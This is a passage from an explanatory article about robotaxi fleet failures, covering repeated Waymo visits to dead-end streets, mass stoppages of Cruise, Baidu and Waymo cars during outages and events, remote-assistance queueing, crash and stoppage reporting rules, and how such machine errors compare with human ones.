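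These were test cars with a human driver aboard. Waymo at first told the local station KPIX that it was "looking into it", according to 9to5Google (2021). It then said the cars had to make a U-turn because of signs on Lake Street, at the end of the block. The city had made Lake a Slow Street, closed to through traffic so people could walk and cycle there. Waymo said the cars were "obeying the same road rules that any car is required to follow".

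This explained the U-turn but not the number of cars. Vice suspected that the cars were heading for a boulevard to the east and turning back each time because Lake Street was closed. Waymo denied this. Its spokesperson said the company had chosen the block as one it "wanted to drive and learn from", and that the cars would have gone straight out by Lake Street if they could. The company added that trips there had grown only in line with its testing across the city.

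If that is true, the software did nothing wrong. But Waymo didn't explain what its cars could still learn from a fiftieth visit to the block in one day. Crowe (2021), in *Why Waymo’s cars keep hitting same SF dead-end street*, asked the company what it was doing there and had no reply by publication.

It happened again in Atlanta in the spring of 2026, this time with driverless cars. Residents of Battleview Drive told WSB-TV that about 50 empty Waymos had come through their cul-de-sac between 6 and 7 one morning. Children were walking to the school bus at that hour. A neighbor put a child-safety sign in the street, which kept the cars out of the cul-de-sac, but at one point eight of them were stuck in front of it, trying to turn around.

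Waymo told WSB-TV that it had "already addressed this routing behavior". It told FOX 5 Atlanta, for *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*, that it had done so with its "fleet partner", which it didn't name. It also said that its cars wait in busy areas so they can reach riders quickly. That would explain why the cars were empty, but a cul-de-sac is not a busy area. The company did not say why the cars went to Battleview Drive or how many were involved.

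The Atlanta cars and the one in Scottsdale need different remedies. Johns's car repeated its own path, so its onboard software could have counted the laps. On Battleview Drive, as far as anyone reported, a typical car drove in, turned around and left. The repetition existed only across the fleet, so a lap counter in each car would have missed it. The fleet software would have had to do the counting, which doesn't seem difficult. It could send an alert whenever, say, ten empty cars in an hour turn around on a street where none of them picks anyone up.

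Instead, the neighbors did the counting in both cities. The people in the driver's seats on 15th Avenue must have seen the pattern too, but when a resident asked, they said the car was programmed and they were just doing their job. To fix a problem like this, someone has to notice it, and the information has to reach a person or a program that can change the route.

Navigation apps have also sent large numbers of human drivers through quiet residential streets, and each driver has as little information about the others as a Waymo does. But those drivers have destinations. A taxi driver who found no passengers at the end of a cul-de-sac would be unlikely to return the next morning, and even less likely to return with 49 other drivers.

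*Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a November 2026 video in which 23 Waymos made the same choice, lining up behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco instead of turning around. The van had apparently parked in the second lane, and Herger infers that the double solid line kept the cars from passing it. Waiting was a defensible choice for the first car, at least for a minute or two. But the twenty-third joined a line of 22 cars from its own fleet, any of which could have signaled that the street was blocked.

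## Many cars stopping at once

The 23 Waymos on Brannan Street lined up one by one. At other times, dozens of robotaxis have stopped within an hour or two, some miles apart, because something they all relied on failed or ran short.

These are correlated failures, as when two Waymos hit the same towed pickup, but on a much larger scale. A shared dependency can make them far more likely. Suppose each of 60 cars is stuck 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, fewer than one car is stuck at any moment, and the chance that 20 are stuck at once is far below one in a billion billion. But if all 60 stop whenever a certain server fails, the chance that all of them are stuck is at least the chance that the server is down. Testing the cars one at a time would reveal the 1% rate but little about the server.

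### Cruise cars cut off from their server

On the night of June 28, 2022, nearly 60 Cruise cars lost contact with a company server and stopped in San Francisco over a 90-minute period. WIRED's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022) takes these figures from internal messages. As many as 20 of the cars were stuck in one jam, some of them in crosswalks. Engadget's *A swarm of Cruise robotaxis blocked San Francisco traffic for hours* places the stalled cars at Gough and Fulton streets, where they blocked traffic for a couple of hours. According to a Reddit post cited by The Drive, the first employee arrived after about 20 minutes and put out warning triangles, and six or seven employees eventually moved the cars by hand.

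Cruise said publicly only that an issue had caused some cars to "cluster together". The server explanation comes from the leaked messages, but because they were internal, it is probably about as reliable as a cause stated by the company. A server failure doesn't explain why the cars clustered, though, since cars that stop wherever they lose contact should be scattered around the city. Perhaps the first to stop at Gough and Fulton blocked the others, or perhaps the cars were all heading the same way.

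Six weeks earlier, on May 18, Cruise had lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes. According to WIRED, staff could not see where the cars were, talk to their riders or use the system for steering stopped cars to the roadside. Cruise replied that the cars "were able to move over" using fallback systems. Even so, the same fault had cut off contact with the cars and disabled the usual means of rescuing them. Sixty cars with flat tires on one night would be easier to handle, because the company could find them and help the worst-placed ones first.

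An anonymous Cruise employee alleged in a letter to state regulators that such losses of contact happened "with regularity". The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had ridden in Cruise's cars, told WIRED that "scaling is what kills you", because problems appear that never came up with fewer cars. A server outage fits this description, since it would have been a minor nuisance with five cars on the road.

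A larger outage happened in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026, when at least 100 Baidu robotaxis reportedly stopped in traffic, some on elevated roads, according to the AI Incident Database. Police reported no injuries, and their preliminary finding was a system failure. One passenger's screen showed a message that help would arrive within five minutes, but after ten nobody had come, and customer service blamed a network fault. Baidu restarted the service in parts of the city in August but had not published the cause by September, according to the Chinese news site FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

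### Two explanations for North Beach

On Friday, August 11, 2023, a day after California's regulators approved Cruise's expansion, about ten of its cars stopped on narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach. Cruise blamed "wireless bandwidth constraints" caused by a large festival, according to Fortune (2023). The festival, Outside Lands, was about four miles away in Golden Gate Park, NBC Bay Area noted. But according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco* (2023), the police confirmed that the festival's crowds had disrupted cell service.

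Cruise changed its account within days. In the new version, reported in KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023), a pedestrian deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped and waited for instructions from a remote adviser. More pedestrians then got in its way, and other Cruise cars that were picking up or dropping off riders lined up behind it. The cars drove on after about 15 minutes. Limited bandwidth still contributed by slowing the advisers' guidance to several cars.

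The right fix depends on which account is correct. If the network caused the jam, Cruise needed better connections or cars that could manage without them. If one blocked car caused it, the fleet software should have stopped sending others down the same street. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, replied that the remote staff could not reach the cars in time either way. He was right, and the delay probably turned a prank on one car into a jam of ten.

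The revision is also a reason to be cautious about any cause a company gives within a day of an incident. Cruise presumably had the logs on Saturday but had not yet worked out what they meant.

### The blackout of December 20, 2025

A fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday shortly before Christmas. Traffic lights began to go dark at about noon. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, halting and then taking turns, and Waymo's cars follow the same rule. But in some cases the software also sends a request to remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and the car waits at the intersection for the answer.

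Waymo introduced these confirmations early in its driverless service "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller outages. If one signal in a neighborhood was broken, a car might wait a few seconds for a person to respond, and that person might prevent a dangerous mistake.

The arrangement worked for about five hours. Waymo (2026) reported in a January filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission that the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals at first. The company began recalling some cars to its depots at about 3 p.m., but only because its own facilities had lost power. At around 5 p.m., the number of requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stayed at the intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

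Waymo does not explain why the surge came at five. The sun sets at about that time in late December, and an unlit signal is presumably harder to recognize on a dark street, so the software may have become less confident. Evening traffic may also have made the intersections harder to judge. Michele Riva, an engineer riding home in a Waymo, told Fortune (2025) that the car kept going through quieter streets, even with people crossing, then stopped without warning at a very busy intersection where the signals were out, a minute from his destination.

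The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes, an average of just under two stops per car. The article reprinted by The Star and a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority both treat roughly the total number of stops as a number of cars.

More than 96% of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 according to the Transportation Authority, though Waymo says some of these cars had parked out of the way. Waymo also says the count includes cars stopped by ordinary congestion or another stationary vehicle rather than a dark signal. Even if every stoppage had happened at a dark signal, that would be about one for every four crossed. The cars could evidently handle most of these intersections,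 but the failures still blocked streets across a large part of the city.

### Thirty-one calls

City officials had trouble reaching Waymo too. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing on March 2, 2026, that dispatchers had made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One of her staff spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's executives himself and got through almost immediately.

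The hotline, like remote assistance, was a shared service that could not keep up with demand. Waymo attributed the hotline's slow answers to the same surge in requests for remote assistance. When a car blocked a street, it therefore waited for remote assistance while a dispatcher waited on the phone to report it.

According to the Transportation Authority, at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Pat Rabbitt, a deputy fire chief, described a Waymo that entered an area it was supposed to avoid, so a firefighter had to deal with it in person (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo says it knows of two cars that first responders moved by hand. Carroll's testimony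 suggests there were more, but the city has not given a higher count.

Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, told the hearing, "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," as quoted in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Cooper also said that Waymo delayed pausing the service because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. That is a fair reason to let current trips finish, but a weaker one for accepting new riders while the backlog grew.

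Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout had exposed an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble. The distinction is useful but hard to apply here, because the rule that made a car wait for confirmation was part of its software and was reasonable only as long as someone could answer quickly.

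### How the wait grows

A simple calculation shows how Waymo's 70 or so remote assistants could cope for hours and then fall far behind.

Suppose *N* cars are driving in the blackout area and *c* helpers answer their requests. A car drives for *Z* minutes, reaches an intersection where it needs confirmation, waits *W* minutes for a free helper, and spends *S* minutes getting an answer. The cycle then repeats, so each car makes one request every *Z* + *W* + *S* minutes, and together the cars make *N*/(*Z* + *W* + *S*) requests a minute.

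The helpers can answer at most *c*/*S* requests a minute. If requests arrive faster than that, the wait grows. It doesn't grow forever, because a car that is waiting makes no new requests. The wait settles where the two rates are equal, which gives

*W* = *N* × *S*/*c* − *Z* − *S*,

or zero if the result is negative.

With 800 cars, 70 helpers, half a minute per answer and two minutes of driving between requests, the long-run wait is about 3.2 minutes. At any moment, about 450 cars would be waiting for a helper, 70 getting an answer and 280 driving. If the cars drive for six minutes between requests instead of two, there is almost no wait.

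| Situation | Cars | Helpers | Minutes per answer | Minutes of driving between requests | Long-run wait in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent requests | 800 | 70 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Rarer requests | 800 | 70 | 0.5 | 6 | Almost none |
| Half the cars | 400 | 70 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Half the helpers busy elsewhere | 800 | 35 | 0.5 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Slower answers | 800 | 70 | 1 | 2 | 8.4 |

In the first situation, the helpers keep up as long as the cars drive for at least 5.2 minutes between requests. Below that, each minute cut from the driving time adds a minute to the wait. This may be why the afternoon went smoothly and the evening did not, even though the outage had begun at noon. A moderate increase in requests could have been enough to overwhelm the helpers.

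The half minute per answer and the driving times are invented. The 829 cars were not all in the area at once, and the helpers also served Waymo's other cities, so both *N* and *c* should be lower than in the first row. The actual count of stoppages also suggests that the first row exaggerates the problem. Seventy helpers working without a break would answer 140 requests a minute, or 7,700 in the 55 minutes before Waymo suspended service, and nearly all of those requests would come from cars that stood still for more than two minutes. Waymo logged only 1,593 such stoppages in 11 hours. The real overload must have been milder, or confined to part of the 55 minutes.

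Waymo could settle the matter by publishing how many requests arrived each minute and how long each one took. At the hearing, its representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car.

### Other possible causes

Soon after the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith suggested several explanations, which he labeled as speculation. One, which other experts also suspected, was that the cars had lost wireless communications. That explanation does not fit a backlog of requests, because the requests had to reach Waymo before they could pile up, though some cars may still have had poor connections.

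Another possibility is that the helpers answered but the cars rejected all their advice, which could well happen at a crowded intersection without lights. Most of the cars eventually drove on, so they can't have rejected everything. But a car that rejects one answer and needs a second takes twice as much of the helpers' time. In the table, doubling the time per answer raises the wait from 3.2 to 8.4 minutes.

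Smith also raised the way companies sort and assign requests, which he had found inadequate elsewhere in the industry. He wrote that poor handling could cause "spiraling delays" beyond those caused by a staff shortage. If five Waymos are lined up at a dark signal, all requesting help, and a helper answers the third car first, the answer is wasted. That car can't move until the two ahead of it have gone, and by then it may need to ask again. A helper who knew the order of the line would answer the front car first and perhaps free all five.

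Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and Smith suspected that systems treating each car as independent would have trouble untangling them. His suggestions about sorting requests and untangling blocked cars have the most support. Waymo told the hearing that it had since created a kind of triage system for operational problems. This suggests the company saw room for improvement, though it doesn't prove that the earlier system made the delays worse.

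### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main change made the requests rarer. It can now mark a region as blacked out and send that information to its cars before they reach a dark signal there. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the hearing that in such cases the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This lengthens the driving time between requests in the calculation.

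The company also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should let it take cars off the road sooner. City officials also asked Waymo to add staff, and Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who led the hearing, referred to Waymo's commitments to do so. According to the Transportation Authority, Waymo would not say when its capacity would increase.

With fewer confirmations, people have fewer chances to stop a car that would wrongly drive on. Waymo says its cars recognized dead signals correctly in the vast majority of situations that day, which supports the change. But it hasn't published how often the helpers told a car not to go, so it's unclear how much protection the confirmations gave.

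The change also applies only to blackouts. If anything else made hundreds of cars request help at once, their requests would still go to the same small group of people.

### The gridlock of July 4, 2026

More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for Independence Day fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge, which was closed. The city's emergency center received reports of stalled Waymos more than two hours before the 9:30 p.m. show. By the end of the night, dozens of the cars were stranded in the Presidio, the park at the southern end of the bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) quotes a passenger, Rose Peterson, who saw "just a row of Waymos" and no normal cars.

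Waymo had prepared for the event by sending an employee to the emergency center, restricting where riders could hail its cars and having a team ready to take manual control of stuck ones. Several cars still ran out of battery power. Barmann (2026) reports in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that Waymo confirmed this but did not say how many. Tow trucks could not get through the traffic, and the cars stayed in place for two hours, according to a letter from the city's emergency department.

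An electric car uses little energy standing still, but a robotaxi's sensors and computers keep drawing power. Suppose they and the air conditioning use 3 kilowatts and the battery holds 90 kilowatt-hours. A full battery would then last 30 hours, and one with a tenth of its charge left would last three. On these invented figures, the cars that ran out of power must have been low on charge when they got stuck in traffic. Fleet software would normally send such a car to a charger, but the car can't get there if the road is jammed.

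The cause of the earlier stalls is less clear. Waymo first blamed "extreme traffic congestion" and later "a number of factors". Many people in the area reported losing cell service, so some cars may have lost contact with remote assistance. Koopman told ABC7 that a car without communications can't get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 stuck cars at once in any case. The blackout involved the same shortage of assistants, but there are no figures showing that it also occurred on the night of the earlier stalls.

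Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary that the cars "became immobilized in travel lanes" and brought traffic to a standstill (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). The letter also cited reports that the manual override for emergency workers had not worked as designed (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*). If those reports are right, remote help was in short supply that night and the usual substitute for it also failed.

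People dispute how much of the gridlock Waymo caused. Uber, a competitor, told the city's board of supervisors that a few obstructions can affect the whole network when a district has few ways in and out. A long line of stalled Waymos blocked one such connecting road in the Presidio. But Rafael Mandelman, the board's president, called the cars only one part of a "stew of bad things". The traffic probably trapped the first Waymos, which then made the traffic worse.

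Lurie wants companies to prove that their cars can handle major events before deploying them. San Diego's transit agency had raised a similar concern when it protested Waymo's expansion, citing the December blackout. The California Public Utilities Commission approved the expansion on August 14. In its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the commission said that the protest fell outside the scope of its staff's review and that the Department of Motor Vehicles was responsible for overseeing safe operation on public roads. However, the staff had asked Waymo to describe its procedures for protecting riders during major disruptions.

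Waymo acted earlier when a storm flooded San Francisco's streets on November 18. It said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that some cars still got stuck and held up traffic. Removing cars early is probably the quickest way to shorten the wait for help. In the table, halving the number of cars cuts the wait from 3.2 minutes to less than half a minute. A company can remove cars before a forecast storm, but not before an unexpected event such as a substation fire.

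### Human drivers in the same jam

Human drivers also jam the streets in a blackout, because a four-way stop handles fewer cars than a working signal. Carroll told the hearing that San Francisco's streets "just kind of went into gridlock" as the city went dark, and police had to direct traffic at intersections. Uber's figures showed that at 9 p.m. on July 4, 66% of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles an hour or slower.

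The trigger was therefore ordinary, and many human drivers had trouble with it at the same time, but they recover differently from Waymos. A driver who is unsure at a dark intersection looks at the other cars, edges forward and goes, usually within seconds. Each additional driver can make those decisions, but 800 more Waymos would share the same number of remote assistants, and any car that needs confirmation has to wait for one of them.

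Some human drivers go through a dark intersection without stopping, which can be much worse than waiting too long. But one driver's hesitation doesn't take up attention that another driver needs.

Calvin Hu was caught in the Cruise outage of June 2022, with stopped cars ahead of, beside and behind him. After a few minutes, he drove over the curbs of the median to get away. Some weeks earlier, Scott Gatz and other drivers had got past four stopped Cruise cars at the same intersection by squeezing through a small gap beside them. None of these drivers had to wait for permission, but that also meant nobody reviewed Hu's decision to drive over the median.

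## How often these failures happen, and what goes unreported

When Cruise's cars lost contact with their server in June 2022, anyone at Gough and Fulton streets could see the jam, but the public learned how many cars had stopped that night only from leaked company messages. Most failures leave no such evidence. Whether the public hears about one depends on who was nearby, whether they recorded it, and whether a rule required the company to report it.

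### How a failure becomes public

Many of the best-known cases became public because a bystander filmed them. People have reason to film a car stuck in wet concrete, but not the cars that drive past the site. A car that freezes for three minutes on a side street before dawn may go unseen, and if it then drives off, there is no public record of the failure.

The number of videos is the number of failures multiplied by the chance that someone films and shares one. If, to use invented figures, people posted videos of nine in ten cars stuck somewhere absurd but only one in 500 ordinary freezes, ten videos of each would represent about 11 stuck cars and 5,000 freezes. Anyone who counted only the videos would think the two failures were equally common. People in a city with a new robotaxi service also probably film more than people who are used to the cars, so a drop in videos over time may only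 mean that people are filming less.

Riders can record what bystanders can't, such as the planned path on the screen and the conversation with the support staff. But nearly half of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, and most riders start filming only after something goes wrong. Joel Johnson, the passenger in the Chandler van, was an exception. His regular videos gave some idea of how often rides went right, but they covered only one rider in one suburb.

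City records cover dull failures better, if someone has time to write them down. San Francisco's fire crews did, but the public saw their memos only because a reporter requested them. The department also introduced a new report title in June 2023, which may have prompted crews to file more memos, so some of that summer's increase could come from more reporting rather than more failures.

Recall reports can include events that no outsider saw, but only if the company or NHTSA treats the problem as a safety defect. They may also omit the cause, as Waymo's report on chains and gates did.

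Regulators partly depend on the same publicity. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about its crash-reporting order, NHTSA says it also uses media reports and consumer complaints to decide what to investigate. A failure that makes a good video is therefore more likely to get an official inquiry. Once an inquiry begins, the company has to hand over cases the agency may not know about, as Waymo did when NHTSA investigated its collisions with chains and gates.

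### Miles and encounters

Understanding AI calculated one of the few available rates, fewer than one incident per 60,000 miles. Waymo and Cruise had driven a little over 4 million miles in San Francisco since the start of 2023, and the fire department had recorded about 60 incidents.

Even a low rate can produce many incidents now that fleets drive much more. Waymo drove about 2.6 million miles a week in California in the third quarter of 2026. At the 2023 rate, that would produce about 38 incidents a week. The real number could be much lower because the software has changed, or higher because crews don't write up every incident.

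In the same quarter, Waymo's California cars made one remote assistance stop every 206 miles, roughly 300 times the rate of incidents the fire department recorded in 2023. Most of those stops presumably bothered nobody, so any claim about how often robotaxis "get stuck" needs to define "stuck".

Miles are also a poor denominator for this kind of failure, because a car can block a fire engine only if it meets one. Suppose a fleet meets an emergency vehicle every 50 miles and mishandles one encounter in 1,000, so it fails once per 50,000 miles. If the company doubles its mileage by adding trips on quiet suburban roads, where its cars meet almost no emergency vehicles, the rate drops to about one failure per 100,000 miles, even though the cars still mishandle one encounter in 1,000.

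Waymo's cars meet active emergency vehicles 50,000 times a week in California and interact with them appropriately in the overwhelming majority of cases, according to Live in the Future's *Waymo Handles 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week*. A company spokesperson gave the figure in July 2026 in response to NHTSA's letter about emergency scenes. Given the state mileage, 50,000 a week is about one encounter every 51 miles. If the cars operating in 2023 met emergency vehicles at the same rate, they had about 78,000 encounters, and the fire department wrote up roughly one in 1,300.

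Live in the Future points out that Waymo did not define "appropriately". "Overwhelming majority" is also vague, since a 99% success rate would leave 500 failures a week and a 99.9% rate would leave 50. An encounter could be anything from an ambulance passing in the opposite direction to a fire that closes the street, so a large number of easy encounters can hide a poor record on the hard ones. The article suggests that cities ask how many encounters caused delays of at least 10, 30 and 60 seconds. Those counts would be more useful than any overall success rate.

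Nobody has a comparable count for human drivers. Their cars don't log each ambulance they meet, and paramedics have little reason to report a driver who hesitated for ten seconds and then moved. The Understanding AI article guessed that robotaxis were the bigger nuisance to emergency crews but couldn't say by how much. Cameras on a sample of ambulances could settle the question, because they would record both kinds of driver on the same streets and by the same standard.

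### What companies have to report

The main federal rule is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on June 16, 2025, and runs for three years. It covers crashes on public roads if the automated driving system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. A crash means a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. Someone else's impact also counts if the robotaxi contributed to it without touching anything, for example by braking suddenly.

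Companies have five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to the hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs a tow, or any vehicle involved hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. They report less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, they must still report the crash if the robotaxi hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

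The order therefore covers a scraped gate but not a blocked ambulance. Some commenters in 2026 wanted NHTSA to add near misses and fleet mileage. The agency declined, arguing that this would increase the burden on companies and that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to allow "apples-to-apples" comparisons. This leaves the agency without a routine count of the failures it complained about in its July letter, though its argument is reasonable for a crash database. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which will give people another chance to ask for such a count.

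California's utilities commission comes closer to covering stoppages. In a 2024 decision, it defined a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, including remote assistance. Companies submit this data in quarterly reports. Applied literally to events on California's public roads, the two sets of rules would work as follows:

| Event | Crash report to NHTSA | California stoppage count |
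|---|---|---|
| Car hits a gate, does $300 of damage and drives on | Yes, monthly | No |
| Car blocks an ambulance for six minutes until remote staff help | No | Yes |
| Car blocks an ambulance for 90 seconds | No | No |
| Car circles a roundabout eight times | No | No |
| Car honks at other robotaxis for an hour | No | No |
| Car drives down a closed freeway lane and hits nothing | No | No |

The two-minute threshold keeps ordinary pauses out of the count, but it also excludes stops like the one that blocked an ambulance on Nueces Street in Austin for about a minute.

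California's Department of Motor Vehicles finalized new rules on April 28, 2026, without changing the commission's requirements, according to Inside Global Tech. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying for its first permit to run a driverless service to report any vehicle immobilizations from the previous 12 months. This mainly affects newcomers, since Waymo already has a permit. The cars must also store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and the company must keep it for three years. That requirement doesn't apply to a car that freezes without a collision, though the data would be just as useful for explaining why it froze.

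Police in California can now create a record even when there is no crash. Since July 1, 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, according to Particle.news' *California Lets Police Ticket Driverless Cars, Clears Testing for Autonomous Trucks*. The company must forward each notice to the department within 72 hours, or 24 hours in serious cases. But an officer has to witness the violation, and honking or circling may not break any traffic law.

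The same rules require companies to answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds and to obey electronic orders to avoid an area. At the San Francisco hearing on the blackout, Bilal Mahmood had contrasted the 30-second standard with the nearly hour-long wait on Waymo's hotline, The Voice of San Francisco reported. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) describes a proposed federal law that would set the same standard nationwide. A hotline with a deadline could also produce better data, because each call would give the time and place of a blockage that might otherwise go unrecorded.

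### The stoppage count Waymo withheld

Three weeks after the blackout, on January 9, 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how many of its cars had stopped. Jack Stoddard, a lawyer for the company, replied that the specific number was not yet available and that the preliminary information Waymo had given regulators was confidential. The commission's transcript, *Prehearing Conference* (2026), records the exchange that followed.

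Robert Mason, the administrative law judge, asked whether the number of stopped cars alone was confidential. Stoddard said it was. When Mason asked how, Stoddard said a competitor could combine the number with a map of the dark traffic lights and learn how Waymo uses its fleet. Mason asked about a hypothetical figure of 75 cars, got the same answer, and again asked how. He also pointed out that the commission had not ruled on Waymo's trade secret claim.

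The Voice of San Francisco, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, described this as a reprimand. In the transcript, Mason presses Stoddard and asks the audience not to laugh, but he does not rebuke Stoddard.

On January 30, Waymo published the number of stoppages and the number of its cars that had driven in the affected area, while still claiming confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports. The disclosure makes the original objection harder to accept, because the number of cars shows how Waymo uses its fleet much more directly than the stoppage count it had withheld.

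The company's argument is stronger for detailed records. A rival with the time and place of every stop for a year could probably work out where Waymo's cars gather and which neighborhoods have the most demand. In 2022, a California court let Waymo keep parts of its records with state regulators secret. But according to Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022), a key factor seems to have been that the unnamed party who wanted the records never intervened in the case, so the ruling is weak evidence of whether the claim would succeed against an active opponent.

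Waymo also objects that the count can mislead. It told the commission that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain in every case that the car needed the help it received. The concern about accuracy is fair, but it is a reason to publish the number with an explanation, as Waymo eventually did.

At the January hearing, Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance argued that the public's need to know what happens in an emergency overrides any claim to confidentiality. He called the blackout a possible "dress rehearsal" for an earthquake. Cindy Reyes, who spoke for unions that represent ride-hailing drivers, said companies in that industry had used trade secret claims to delay the release of data. Both speakers represented people who compete with robotaxis for work. Still, the city had to plan around these cars and could not do so properly without knowing how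 many had stopped, where and for how long.

Consumer Reports (2026) similarly argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. It also criticizes NHTSA for requiring a report only once a company has been notified of a crash. Ford, for example, learned two weeks later, from a social media post, of a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system. This gap matters less for robotaxis, because their operators monitor their own fleets and usually find out quickly. The bigger gap for robotaxis is that the order doesn't cover failures without a crash.

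### What "fixed in a software update" means

Companies often respond to an odd failure by announcing that they have updated the software. The announcement shows that they found something worth changing. The change can also reach the whole fleet quickly, which is an advantage over retraining thousands of drivers.

But the announcement rarely reveals what was wrong or how widely the fix applies, as with the circling car in Scottsdale. An update can also have side effects, like the jam in the cul-de-sac after the first fix for the honking.

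Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo announced a fleet-wide update after the blackout. The update is specific enough to test, because if it works, the cars should request fewer confirmations at dark signals in the next large outage. Waymo could publish that number.

A recall usually provides more information than an announcement, including the number of vehicles, a description of the defect and the remedy, but it may not show that the remedy worked. In the spring, robotaxis entered a closed lane about once per 29,000 construction zones. At that rate, with 10,000 zones a day and the same independent risk on each pass, nine days without a failure would happen by luck only about one time in 20, so an engineer might conclude that the update had helped.

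However, the entries came in clusters, so the risks were not independent. Rivers lists no entries for the three months after the June update. That gap is ten times as long as the nine-day test requires, but apparently only because the cars had not met a layout that causes failures, or because nobody had reported it when they did. A better test would recreate the layouts that caused the failures and run the old and new software through each one many times.

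When a car fails after an update, outsiders also need to know which software version it was running to tell whether the fix failed or had not yet reached that car. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to its crash data, lists three fields that companies may ask the agency to keep confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash.

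## Are these errors unlike human ones?

People who watch a robotaxi circle a parking lot often conclude that machines err in ways people don't. Schneier and Sanders (2025) make this claim about AI in general in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. They argue that AI errors differ from human ones in their "weirdness", rather than in their frequency or severity.

On their account, human errors follow patterns. People go wrong at the edge of what they know, and someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. People also make more mistakes when tired or distracted, and they often admit when they don't know something. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, make mistakes on any subject at seemingly random times, and give wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

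The difference matters because most safeguards are designed for human errors. Casinos rotate their dealers because people get careless at repetitive work, and hospital staff mark a patient's limb so that the surgeon operates on the correct one. On roads, rumble strips wake drowsy drivers, but they don't help when a car's software has selected a closed lane with high confidence.

Schneier and Sanders were writing mainly about language models, and their description fits robotaxi failures only in part. The failures cluster heavily, with 12 of Waymo's 13 entries into freeway work zones in spring 2026 falling on two days. A car that stops and requests remote assistance is also doing roughly what a person does when admitting ignorance. The Cruise car that drove into wet concrete fits the description better, because nothing public suggests that its software detected any uncertainty before the wheels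 sank.

In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023), Missy Cummings, an automation researcher and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argues that driving software and language models both guess from patterns in their training data, so both fail in ways that are hard to predict. One of her examples is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. In another, from June 2022, a Cruise car was turning left when its software predicted that an oncoming car would turn too, although that car was going too fast to do so. The Cruise car stopped in its path, and the crash injured people in both vehicles. Cummings concludes that such systems lack judgment under uncertainty.

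But an error that is hard to predict can still resemble a human one. Human drivers also hesitate halfway through a left turn. Phantom braking is better evidence that machine errors differ from human ones, because a person can usually say what they braked for.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologist James Reason sorts human errors by intention in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*. In a slip, the plan is fine but the action goes wrong, as when someone switches on the kettle instead of the toaster. In a lapse, memory fails, as when someone forgets to post a letter. In a mistake, the action goes as planned but the plan was wrong. The person may have misapplied a good rule, failed to apply a good rule, applied a bad one, or had no rule for a new situation.

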